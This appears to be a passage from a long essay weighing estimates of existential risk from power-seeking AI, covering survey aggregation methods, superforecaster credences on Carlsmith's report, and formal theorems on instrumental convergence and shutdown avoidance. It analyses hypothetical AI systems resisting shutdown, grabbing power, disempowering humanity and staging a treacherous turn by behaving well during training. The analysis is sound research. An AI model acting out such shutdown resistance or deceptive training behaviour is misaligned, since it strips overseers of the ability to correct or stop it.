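He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but he asked people to suppose that someone had built AGI, and he dropped the 2070 deadline. To exclude misuse, he also added a premise that nobody would deliberately order the AI to do something catastrophic.

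| Premise | Average, everyone | Average, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody orders it to cause a catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
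| Product of the averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Froolow thought that multiplying the averages was a mistake because it ignored how widely the answers varied. Instead, he had a computer pick one person's answer at random, separately for each of the six questions, and multiply the six answers, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and only about 5% were 50% or higher. His 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results, found by multiplying them all together and taking the 5,000th root.

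Many of the results are low because one low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer can't make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. Froolow found the same lopsided pattern when he used credences from Carlsmith and his reviewers, and again when he merged some of the premises to leave only four.

He borrowed the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), which is about why we haven't seen any aliens. Suppose God flipped a coin and made 10 billion alien civilizations if it came up heads, and none if it came up tails. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone, so we shouldn't be surprised to see no aliens.

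The average number of civilizations is misleading here because we wanted to know the chance that there are any aliens at all, and we can't work that out from the average. The AI case is different in an important way, because we want to know the chance of a catastrophe, and the numbers Froolow is averaging are already chances of a catastrophe.

### Why the mean matters more than the median

Imagine that a catastrophe requires two things to happen. You think each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, you have no idea which, and learning one probability wouldn't change your estimate of the other. There are four equally likely cases, in which the risk is 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%.

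The median and the geometric mean are both 9%, and in three cases out of four the risk is below 10%. But the ordinary mean is 25%, which is also the product of the two average probabilities, 50% and 50%. If there were 400 planets, 100 in each case, we would expect 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 catastrophes. If you lived on one of them and didn't know which case it was in, your chance of a catastrophe would be 25%.

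The mean is therefore the figure to use when we must decide without learning more. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and we could prevent it for $10 billion. Someone who used the median would expect to lose $9 billion by doing nothing and would decline to pay, but the average loss from doing nothing would be $25 billion.

The spread of possible risks still matters if we can find out which case we are in. If we could find out before deciding whether to pay for prevention, we would pay only when the risk was 81%. Our average cost, including the catastrophes we chose not to prevent, would then fall from $10 billion to $7.25 billion, so the information would be worth up to $2.75 billion. This supports Froolow's main practical recommendation, to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, but it doesn't justify lowering the estimate to 1.6% in the meantime.

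The simple mean of Froolow's simulations is perhaps 15%. Because the computer chose each answer independently, the mean should be close to the product of the averages, 18.7%, however much people disagree. Froolow accepts that people could argue about whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and says he cares more about the claim that the risk is probably below 3%. That claim can be true even if our credence in a catastrophe should be 15% or more.

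A more difficult dispute is about how to combine different people's opinions. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, the mean is 25.5%. Some statisticians would convert both figures into odds and take the geometric mean, which gives about 9%. This method is attractive because, if both forecasters learn the same new fact and agree on how strong the evidence is, it gives the same answer whether you combine their opinions before or after they take the fact into account, while the ordinary mean can give different answers.

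The best way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If you think one of the two has the right model of the world, but you can't tell which, the mean of their probabilities is the right choice. If each knows something the other doesn't, the geometric mean of the odds may be better, because a forecaster who says 1% probably has a strong reason. In debates about AI, we usually don't know which of these descriptions is more accurate.

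Geometric means also give extreme sceptics a lot of influence. Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave credences for all six premises, and the geometric mean of their multiplied credences is about 1.2%. Leaving out Thorstad raises it to about 4.7%, while the ordinary mean changes much less, from about 11% to 13%. Froolow reduced this problem a little by changing every answer of 0% to 1%, but someone who answered 0.1% then counted as more sceptical than someone who answered 0%.

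Froolow admits that his simulations have another weakness. They take each answer from a different person, and this removes any connection between the premises, but people who are pessimistic about one premise are often pessimistic about others. If we mix the answers of Carlsmith's nine reviewers in the same way, the mean risk is only about 5.6%, half of the 11% we get by keeping each person's answers together. The mixing creates imaginary forecasters who hold, for example, Kokotajlo's view of alignment and Thorstad's view of disempowerment, though perhaps nobody would hold both.

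Finally, a survey measures what people think. If half of the simulated forecasters put the risk below 3%, we can infer a 50% chance that the true risk is below 3% only if the range of opinions happens to match the range of real possibilities. Froolow considers this the weakest part of his argument.

### Who makes the estimates

In Froolow's survey, people who considered themselves experts put the overall risk at 39%, compared with 23% for the whole group. He thought the difference was easy to explain, since only people who find AI very worrying would spend the time needed to become experts.

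An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument for AI risk. Of these, 900 think the risk is 0.1%, and 1% of them go on to study it. The other 100 think it is 20%, and half of them go on to study it. The average estimate is about 2% among all 1,000 but about 17% among the 59 who study it, even though nobody has changed their mind or been dishonest. Either average could be closer to the truth, since the people who study the risk may be right to take the argument seriously.

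The most dismissive people may never give an estimate. Thorstad says the most common reason leading journals reject his criticisms of effective altruism is that an editor or referee thinks the ideas are too weak to need criticizing. One editor who rejected his paper on power-seeking described the arguments it examined as ranging from "silly napkin-math" to "speculative metaphysics". Academics like this are unlikely to spend days reviewing a long report on AI risk. But someone who dismisses an argument that quickly may not have understood it, so we shouldn't simply add their views to the average.

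It would be better to ask people chosen for their skill at forecasting. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, did this with Carlsmith's report. It recruited 21 of them to review the report and give credences on their own. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where they could challenge one another and change their minds, and some other superforecasters added forecasts. These are the medians of their final answers, from May 2023:

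| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Total | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070, will have strong incentives to do so, and will find alignment difficult. Carlsmith's credences give 21%. But he thought that if all this happened, there was a 25% chance of catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters' medians for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%.

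Their total was low because they mostly expected people to prevent the worst damage or stop it from getting out of control, not because they thought advanced AI was implausible or alignment would be easy. This reasoning is much closer to Aschenbrenner's objection than to Thorstad's doubts about whether AI systems would seek power.

All six of the superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their stated total. The two figures don't have to match, because the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the next. Some of the superforecasters may also have estimated the total separately, as Kokotajlo seems to have done.

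Carlsmith became somewhat less confident in his own view but didn't move far towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how much to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. He also thought that whether losing control would be a catastrophe was largely a philosophical question, so he saw less reason to defer to them there. If they had agreed with him only about that premise, their total would have risen from 1% to about 2.4%.

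He also said that he already knew many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did, and had taken this into account. That is reasonable if the superforecasters told him only what he expected to hear. But he acknowledged that if higher estimates from them would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried, at least a little.

In the second part of the exercise, the superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that anyone would build AGI by 2070. Progress since then has made this look far too low, and superforecasters in general have underestimated AI by more than AI experts have. This is a good reason to give less weight to their views on how quickly AI will improve. But it has little direct effect on their 1% total, because they had already put feasibility at 80%, and raising that to 100% would increase the total only to 1.25%.

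The indirect effect could be larger. If AI improves faster than the superforecasters expected, people will have less time to learn from early failures, and the superforecasters' low credences for high-impact failures and disempowerment may depend on that time. Doubling both credences would raise the total to about 4%, close to Carlsmith's original estimate. But a forecaster can be wrong about how fast a technology will improve and still be right about how people will respond when it becomes dangerous. The 5% for disempowerment is the most important number in the superforecasters' estimate, and their record on AI progress doesn't test it directly.

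## Whether power-seeking can be proved from weak assumptions

If someone could prove that advanced AI agents will seek power, nobody would need to estimate how likely that is. Several researchers have tried to turn Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal reasoning into theorems. The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is about what the theorems assume and whether those assumptions fit the AI systems people train.

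### Regions and resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) imagine a universe made up of separate regions. An agent acts in each region, gaining or spending resources such as energy or technology. It gives a value to the final state of each region, adds these values up, and chooses the plan with the highest total.

Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in one region, such as the one where humans live. It can gain resources there without any lasting loss, and they would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that all of the agent's best plans then include taking resources from that region. This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region. For example, if what happens in the human region could change the agent's total score by at most 5 points, and the resources would gain it 8 points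 elsewhere, it will still take some.

In their main example, each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a digit for a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it doesn't care about a region, and there are enough 0s to fix elsewhere, it burns all of that region's digits except perhaps one. If it does care, it turns what it can into 1s and burns the rest. In both cases it destroys the original pattern, which someone else may have valued.

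This is a good reply to people who say that a powerful AI would leave us alone because there is far more energy elsewhere in the solar system, since the agent could take that energy and ours too. But the theorem implies only that the agent will do something in the region that brings in resources, which could mean stripping it bare or putting up one solar panel.

The model also assumes that the agent's goals depend on things that resources can change. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, called this "a big assumption" in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* and looked for a proof that didn't mention resources.

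### Turner's theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which a major machine learning conference accepted in 2021, uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent making one choice after another. The model has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent's current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives whenever it is in that state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions so as to get as much reward as possible over time.

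Suppose a cleaning robot is in a hall. It can switch itself off permanently, or it can go into the kitchen. From there it can reach a bedroom and a study. It can stay in any of these three rooms or move between them, but it can't go back to the hall.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they work out how much reward the agent could get from there if it acted perfectly, and average this over many possible reward functions:

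POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. Each step the agent has to wait for a reward multiplies that reward's value by γ. V* is the largest total reward the agent can expect, starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

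Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Once the robot is off, it gets the same reward at every step, so the off state's power is the average of that reward, which is 1/2. From the kitchen, the robot can go straight to whichever of the three rooms has the highest reward and stay there. The highest of three random numbers between 0 and 1 is 3/4 on average, so the kitchen has a power of 3/4.

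These figures depend on which reward functions we average over. If we considered only a function that rewarded being off and nothing else, being off would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a claim that holds whatever function you start with. They take any reward function, list all the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states, and ask what is true of most functions on the list.

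Suppose the rewards for being off and for the three rooms are 8, 4, 2 and 0, in some order. There are 24 possible orders. In 6 of them, being off has the 8, so the robot should switch itself off. In the other 18, one of the rooms has the 8, and a robot with a discount rate of 0.9 should go into the kitchen and on to the best room. Staying on therefore wins by three to one. (If we gave the hall a reward too, there would be 120 orders, but the ratio would be the same for a patient enough robot.)

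We can get this ratio without counting. In any order that favours switching off, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the kitchen gives a new order that favours staying on. Swapping with the bedroom or the study instead gives two more, so three orders favour staying on for each one that favours switching off. If the house had 99 rooms, the ratio would be 99 to 1.

The two main theorems extend this reasoning to other environments:

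- Suppose that, after we rename some states, the agent can do everything from state A that it could do from state B. Then A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions.
- Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a renamed copy of the region another action leads to, and the agent can't reach either region in any other way. Then the first action is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions.

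"Most" allows for a tie here. The three-to-one result depends on the robot's patience. If the robot cared only about its next step, it would compare being off with being in the kitchen, and the 24 orders would split 12 to 12.

Turner and colleagues also prove that agents that maximize average reward over the long run tend not to end up in any given final state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies at once gets one particular "game over" screen, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is better for most ways of rewarding those outcomes.

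It isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power. In one of the paper's examples, a longer path leads to three final states and a shorter path leads to two of them. The longer path gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best choice only a third of the time, when the extra state is the best of the three.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't claim to have proved, that very patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else. They also point out that trained systems rarely act optimally, and that designers try to choose good reward functions.

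### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds a step between the two claims he had distinguished in his blog posts:

1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

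Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, so he pursues money, which is a form of power. But very few people try to take over the world, and most of us wouldn't enjoy running it. Only the third claim is strong enough to support an argument for existential risk.

Misalignment alone isn't enough either. Thorstad thinks a dangerous AI would need either to care far too little about disempowering people or to value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh the harm. Suppose an AI valued leaving people in control at 1,000 points and each new digit of pi at 1 point. It would leave them in control until it saw a way to get more than 1,000 extra digits by taking over.

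Thorstad makes three objections to using Turner's theorems as evidence for the third claim.

He calls one of them premise shifting. The theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, so they answer people who say we could just switch off an AI that was trying to disempower us, but they don't show that an AI would try. This objection is partly right, but the theorems also apply to agents with harmless goals. A cleaning robot that won't let anyone switch it off is a problem even if it isn't trying to disempower anyone. And if an AI could be sure of staying on only by taking control away from people, avoiding shutdown would lead to catastrophe. But that condition is an extra premise, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when agents that seek power in their sense would take it from others. An agent can gain power in that sense without taking any from others, as the robot does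 when it goes into the kitchen and has more options there.

Thorstad also argues that if the counting argument worked, the threat would be easy to remove. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In one state it counts one sheep, in another two, and so on. If we gave the cleaning robot a Dreamland with 100 states, the highest reward would be there in 100 out of every 103 relabellings, and a patient enough robot would usually go in. If this would work on a real AI, we could easily make it harmless. If it wouldn't, because the AI would see little difference between one sheep and the next, then we can infer little from the number of states about what the AI will do, and the case for expecting it to avoid shutdown is weaker too.

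Dreamland would probably fail as a safety measure, because a robot that wants clean floors won't care how many sheep it can count. But this reply assumes we know what the robot wants. We could try to repair the theorem by counting only the states that differ in ways the agent cares about, but that would require the knowledge of its goals that the theorem was meant to do without. So the objection succeeds against the counting argument, although it doesn't show that the danger would be easy to remove.

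Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can't predict how an agent will behave by relabelling its values. If the cleaning robot gives its 8 to being off, it will switch itself off, and the other orderings matter only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Three-quarters of the ways to relabel his values for these four outcomes would rank a crime first. Listing more crimes would raise that proportion without making him any more likely to have been a criminal.

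I think of this as a point about probability: a proportion of relabellings is a probability only if each is equally likely.

Turner and colleagues accept in a footnote that some reward functions may be more likely than others. The share of reward functions that favour power-seeking is therefore not the probability of power-seeking, but this doesn't show that the probability is low. To argue that it is, Thorstad claims that a superintelligent agent could easily learn that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. But an agent can learn that people believe this without caring about it. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, with sensible reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do if it had the chance to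 act.

### What follows from knowing nothing about an agent's goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, will have randomly chosen desires, and asks whether we could still predict anything about her choices. If she has three options and we know nothing about her, we might give each a probability of one in three. An option is a convergent means, in his weak sense, if we should give it more than an equal share of the probability.

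Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and probably fail. People sometimes reply that a superintelligence could get rich with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something you don't want, so this reply assumes something about Sia's desires. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the milk.

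Gallow proves that whenever two options have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. So nobody can deduce Sia's choice from her rationality alone. But some choices are more likely than others, and he finds three such biases.

Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose she can have one prize for certain, a different prize for certain, or a coin toss between two others, and she values each prize at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss averages two values, so it is less likely to be extremely good. It is her best option 29% of the time, compared with 35% for each certain prize.

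She is also biased towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom expected. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Finally, she is biased towards options that give her more choices later. This agrees with Turner's result, since three of the cleaning robot's four possible final states require it to go into the kitchen. But plans that keep more choices open often leave more to chance, which she is biased against. In an online comment, Gallow said he had no idea which of the two biases would be stronger in a particular case.

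Gallow found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. More choices often, but not always, come with more power. Disempowering humanity might even reduce Sia's choices, because there would be fewer agents for her to interact with. He concludes that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the older argument. He also assumes that we know nothing about an agent's final goals, but defines power as the range of lotteries the agent can bring about. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, such as a 70% chance of peace and a 30% chance of war.

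If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a living agent can do nothing, which has roughly the same effect as being dead, or do something else. Free information can't reduce an agent's power, since the agent can always ignore what it learns.

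Real choices are rarely this simple, because gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to prefer. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the agent has to choose between two kinds of influence:

- It can rule out one outcome, leaving a 50% chance of each of the others.
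- It can raise the chance of one outcome to 60%, leaving a 20% chance of each of the others.

An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other two equally will rule out the one it hates, because that guarantees a good result, while the other option gives only an 80% chance of one. An agent that likes just one outcome will choose the other option, because it gives a 60% chance of that outcome instead of 50%. So we can't say which kind of influence is more powerful without knowing what the agent wants.

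This problem disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent in Tarsney's model could do better than that, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. His result is therefore more predictive for an AI with a good chance of controlling the world than for one of many competing AIs.

Even so, whether an agent should try to get absolute power depends on how well it expects to do without trying. Suppose success would lead to the outcome it rates best, at 1, and failure to the one it rates worst, at 0. An agent that expects 0.9 without trying should try only if its chance of success is above 90%, while for one that expects 0.1, a chance above 10% is enough.

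Tarsney also points out that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would gladly accept anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes a source of conflict when agents want different things and won't give way. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random. Developers might give them values that make them uninterested in power or that would make their power harmless.

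### Adding training to the theorems

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that an agent doesn't have to act optimally for results like Turner's to hold. Its decisions only need to be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its target can easily change what it does. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner can send it to any of the three rooms or tell it to switch off. Three of the four instructions keep it on, even if it carries them out clumsily, but an owner who wants it off will tell it to switch off.

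Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to deal with this by considering only goals that fit what an agent did in training. Their example is a video game called CoinRun, in which other researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent might have learned the goal of getting the coin or the goal of reaching the end, since both would have produced the same behaviour in training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

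Now suppose an agent finds itself in a new situation, from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. One of its actions would shut it down permanently. We can't tell from its behaviour in training how it values these new states, so we can swap their rewards and get another goal that fits the training equally well. As with the cleaning robot, different swaps turn each goal that favours shutdown into several that don't. If a patient agent has n states it could keep returning to, at least n out of every n + 1 goals that fit the training lead it to avoid shutdown. That is three-quarters if n is 3, and 99% if n is 99.

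Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions, and their conclusion depends mostly on two of them. One is that training picks a goal at random from those consistent with the training data. Their own CoinRun example suggests otherwise. The agent had learned to go to the end of the level, and it did the same in levels it hadn't seen, rather than assigning a random value to each unfamiliar state. A robot that learned to value clean floors in one house would probably value them in the next house too.

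The theorem also assumes that the new situation has nothing in common with training, so the shutdown state has to be new as well. If developers had often switched the robot off in training and rewarded it for cooperating, the theorem wouldn't apply. The robot might still learn to tell a practice shutdown from a real one, but we would need evidence about the robot to know how likely that was.

Turner himself now rejects this way of predicting what training will produce. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he repeats the example of a neural network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from only 992 sums. There are about 100 million such sums, with 19,999 possible answers to each, so almost every function that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong. If training had picked one of these functions at random, the network would have learned nothing useful,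 but it did well on sums it had not been trained on.

Turner jokes in the same memo that he is an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" because he wrote two papers on them. He says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking because he believed that AI systems trained with rewards would try to maximize reward. In an earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that this is not generally true, because rewards change a network during training without necessarily making it try to maximize reward. Turner and colleagues have added a warning to their original paper that optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced from real-world learned policies".

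In the memo, he says he is still concerned that people will turn AI systems into agents and tell them to complete large projects. The theorems may be more relevant to such systems, because an agent told to finish a large project will usually do better if it stays on.

### The assumptions about training that remain

Part of the older argument can still be proved mathematically. An agent that always chooses the best plan for its goals will take nearly absolute power if it can do so easily and safely, unless it can already achieve those goals almost as well without that power. This holds for almost any goal about outcomes, however the agent was trained.

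To get from there to a catastrophe caused by a trained AI, the conditions that Omohundro and Bostrom relied on, such as a goal that extends into the future, still have to hold. So do these:

- Training gives the AI goals that it still pursues in unfamiliar situations.
- It doesn't also give the AI an aversion to overruling people that holds up in those situations, or the AI's other goals outweigh that aversion.
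- The AI gets a good enough chance of taking control, and taking it means disempowering people.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect training to strengthen an AI's bad goals. An AI preparing for what Bostrom called a treacherous turn would earn high rewards by behaving well, and these rewards would reinforce the goals that led it to do so. This could happen, but only if the AI already has such goals and understands its situation before training removes those goals.

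The theorems don't describe how training shapes an AI's goals, so they can't settle whether training will produce such an AI. Anyone estimating the risk still needs a credence that training will go wrong in these ways.

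## What is lost when power-seeking is an empirical premise

Carlsmith states the link between bad goals and power-seeking as a hypothesis about APS systems that are less than fully aligned, and doesn't try to prove it. If some of such a system's misaligned behaviour involves planning, with strategic awareness, in pursuit of problematic objectives, then "in general and by default", he writes, we should expect the system to be less than fully PS-aligned too. He calls this instrumental convergence, though it is narrower than Bostrom's thesis of the same name.

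The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a system is less than fully PS-aligned if even one possible input would lead it to seek power in unintended ways. Bob the contractor does his job even though he isn't fully PS-aligned either. Someone certain of the hypothesis would still have to estimate how often real systems would receive inputs that lead to unintended power-seeking.

Carlsmith says the hypothesis is "not a conceptual claim, but rather an empirical claim". A conceptual claim, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what the words mean, so a single imaginable exception would refute it. Imaginary exceptions don't refute an empirical claim, but supporting the claim requires evidence about what actually happens.

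### The grid that never considers power

Carlsmith himself imagines an exception. Suppose the AI that runs an electricity grid and cuts off a town during storms is an APS system, and carefully plans how to send all the power to another town. Taking over more computers would help it calculate, and locking out the engineers would stop them from reconnecting the first town. But the AI never considers plans like these. This description is consistent, so power-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of an APS system with bad objectives.

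Training might produce a system like this. Trainers would presumably punish any power-seeking they could see, and the AI might learn not to think about it at all. Carlsmith says this would be great news, but he suspects it would be hard to achieve. By definition, the AI understands what power would do for it and uses that understanding to make plans. It would have to perform what he calls "a delicate dance", skipping every plan that involved gaining power, even when it was the best one available.

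People seem to manage something similar, since most of us never consider murder when we plan our day. Garfinkel suggested this example to Carlsmith, who replied that people lose almost nothing by never considering murder, because it hardly ever helps them get what they want. They would hate doing it, and many other things discourage it. He expects that people in violent and lawless places who had no such scruples would consider it more often. He also points out that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If he is right, it might be easy to train an AI to ignore power while power is hard to gain, but difficult to maintain that habit once gaining power takes little effort.

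There is some evidence that AI systems can learn that resources are useful without being rewarded for gathering them. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks. When the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, the hiders learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could use it.

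But OpenAI wasn't trying to discourage this behaviour, and Carlsmith thinks OpenAI set up the experiment partly to see whether the AIs would learn to use tools. It's also unclear how much the AIs planned. To test the grid example, researchers would need to train a capable planner not to seek power and then give it a good opportunity to seek power.

### A reason that holds for any design

Omohundro said the drives he described would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. If he were right, we could predict how a machine would behave before anyone had invented it, much as a physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without looking at the blueprints. An empirical premise doesn't allow this, because evidence about AI systems trained one way may be a poor guide to systems trained another way.

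The best reply is that the older argument only ever covered machines that plan and that understand what power could do for them, and not, for example, a chess program that considers only moves on the board. Carlsmith put these conditions into his definition of an APS system. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he told Soares that he had "crafted" the concept of strategic awareness for this purpose. Whether anyone will build such machines is a separate question, which he addresses under feasibility and incentives.

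Useful AI systems might not plan in pursuit of an objective. Carlsmith gives the example of squirrels, which hide nuts for the winter but may not do anything else to help them survive it. An AI could have many impressive skills that are each this limited, and perhaps none of them would lead it to seek power. Soares doubts that such an AI could do the most difficult work. There are countless things to learn about how proteins fold, but only a few matter for building a working molecular machine. He thinks any AI able to concentrate on those few is already planning in pursuit of an objective.

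Garfinkel objects to predicting a technology from the whole range of possible designs. He points out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). If a plane has 100 windows, there are about 10^30 combinations of open and closed windows, and only one has them all closed. But manufacturers want the windows closed, so we shouldn't expect a plane to have one open. To predict what an AI will do, we need to know how its developers will choose among the possible designs and how well they can get the one they want. The older argument needed this information too, so Carlsmith loses little by asking for it.

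### Force beyond a fixed date

Carlsmith's 5% covers the years up to 2070. If nobody had built an APS system by then, the estimate would give no probability for 2071, but Omohundro's argument would apply to the first such system whenever it was built.

The date matters most for the feasibility premise. Carlsmith says his main arguments don't depend on any particular period, although today's systems would be a poorer guide to a later one. If we assume APS systems are feasible, his other five credences multiply to 7.9%, and we could use this figure for a later century if nothing else had changed.

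But other things would probably have changed. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence arrived after 2070. Extra time might help people work out how to align it. Omohundro's argument has the same difficulty, since people may become better at counteracting the drives. His argument could still be used in 2150 to explain why an AI might seek power, but not to estimate how likely engineers were to prevent it.

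### A burden of proof on people who expect safety

If a machine will seek power unless someone prevents it, anyone who wants to switch it on should have to explain what will prevent it. Once power-seeking is a premise with a credence attached, a developer can reply that they put the chance at 10% and ask critics to prove it is higher.

The critics don't need to prove that the probability of catastrophe is higher if the possible harm is bad enough. Carlsmith compares bridges with a laboratory that stores an engineered virus with a significant chance of killing nearly everyone if it escaped. Nobody expects a bridge to withstand a nuclear attack, but he thinks the laboratory should, because even an unlikely attack would be too great a risk. Passengers would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, and they would be right to demand evidence of safety from an airline that considered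 a 95% chance of landing safely good enough.

This justifies asking developers for evidence before they act, but it doesn't settle what anyone should believe in the meantime. We can assume by default that a bird flies because we have seen many birds. Nobody has comparable experience of APS systems, so the claim that they seek power by default needs evidence too. Garfinkel thinks we should take any suggestion of an existential risk extremely seriously, even if we don't find the argument convincing. But he thinks people should work out the argument properly before they treat it as settled or commit too many resources to it.

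### Guidance about which assumption to break

A derivation shows which assumptions to change to avoid the conclusion. If the chess robot resists shutdown because it cares about future games, its designers could try to make it care only about tonight's. A list of credences is less helpful, because halving any one of Carlsmith's six credences halves the product. To choose between working on alignment and working on incentives, we also need to know which credence would be easiest to reduce.

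Carlsmith's discussion of alignment does provide this kind of guidance. For example, he considers giving AI systems short-term objectives, because an AI that cares only about the next hour has little to gain from a plan that takes years. But he argues that people will want AI systems to run companies and carry out long experiments, and that training on tasks with many steps may produce long-term objectives anyway.

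He also considers specialized systems. An AI that was brilliant at cancer research but bad at hacking and persuasion might be almost as useful for finding a cure, and would be much less dangerous. But customers often prefer one flexible system to several narrow ones, just as they carry a phone instead of a separate torch, camera and microphone. Some narrow skills are also dangerous by themselves. For example, an AI specialized in hacking could copy itself onto computers all over the world.

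Each of these proposals is meant to remove one of the conditions the older derivation relied on. A researcher who starts from Carlsmith's credences can therefore get the same guidance, but only from the reasons behind those credences.

### One explanation for several steps

In the older argument, the usefulness of power explains nearly everything that goes wrong, including why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal is dangerous, why it does so much damage, and why people can't simply turn it off. Carlsmith's list separates these into alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment, and it doesn't include instrumental convergence.

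All three premises depend on the claim that planners with bad objectives usually seek power. If such planners didn't, it would be much easier to build practically PS-aligned systems, since developers could get the objectives wrong and still be safe. Failures would more often resemble the fault in the electricity grid, where the damage is limited by the power that people have already given the system. The system also wouldn't resist when people tried to correct the fault.

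Suppose he learned that the hypothesis was false and lowered his credences in alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment to, say, 10%, 30% and 10%. His estimate would fall from 5.1% to about 0.15%. If he lowered only alignment difficulty and forgot the other two, it would be 1.3%, almost nine times as high. Neither estimate is zero, partly because training might lead an AI to value power for its own sake.

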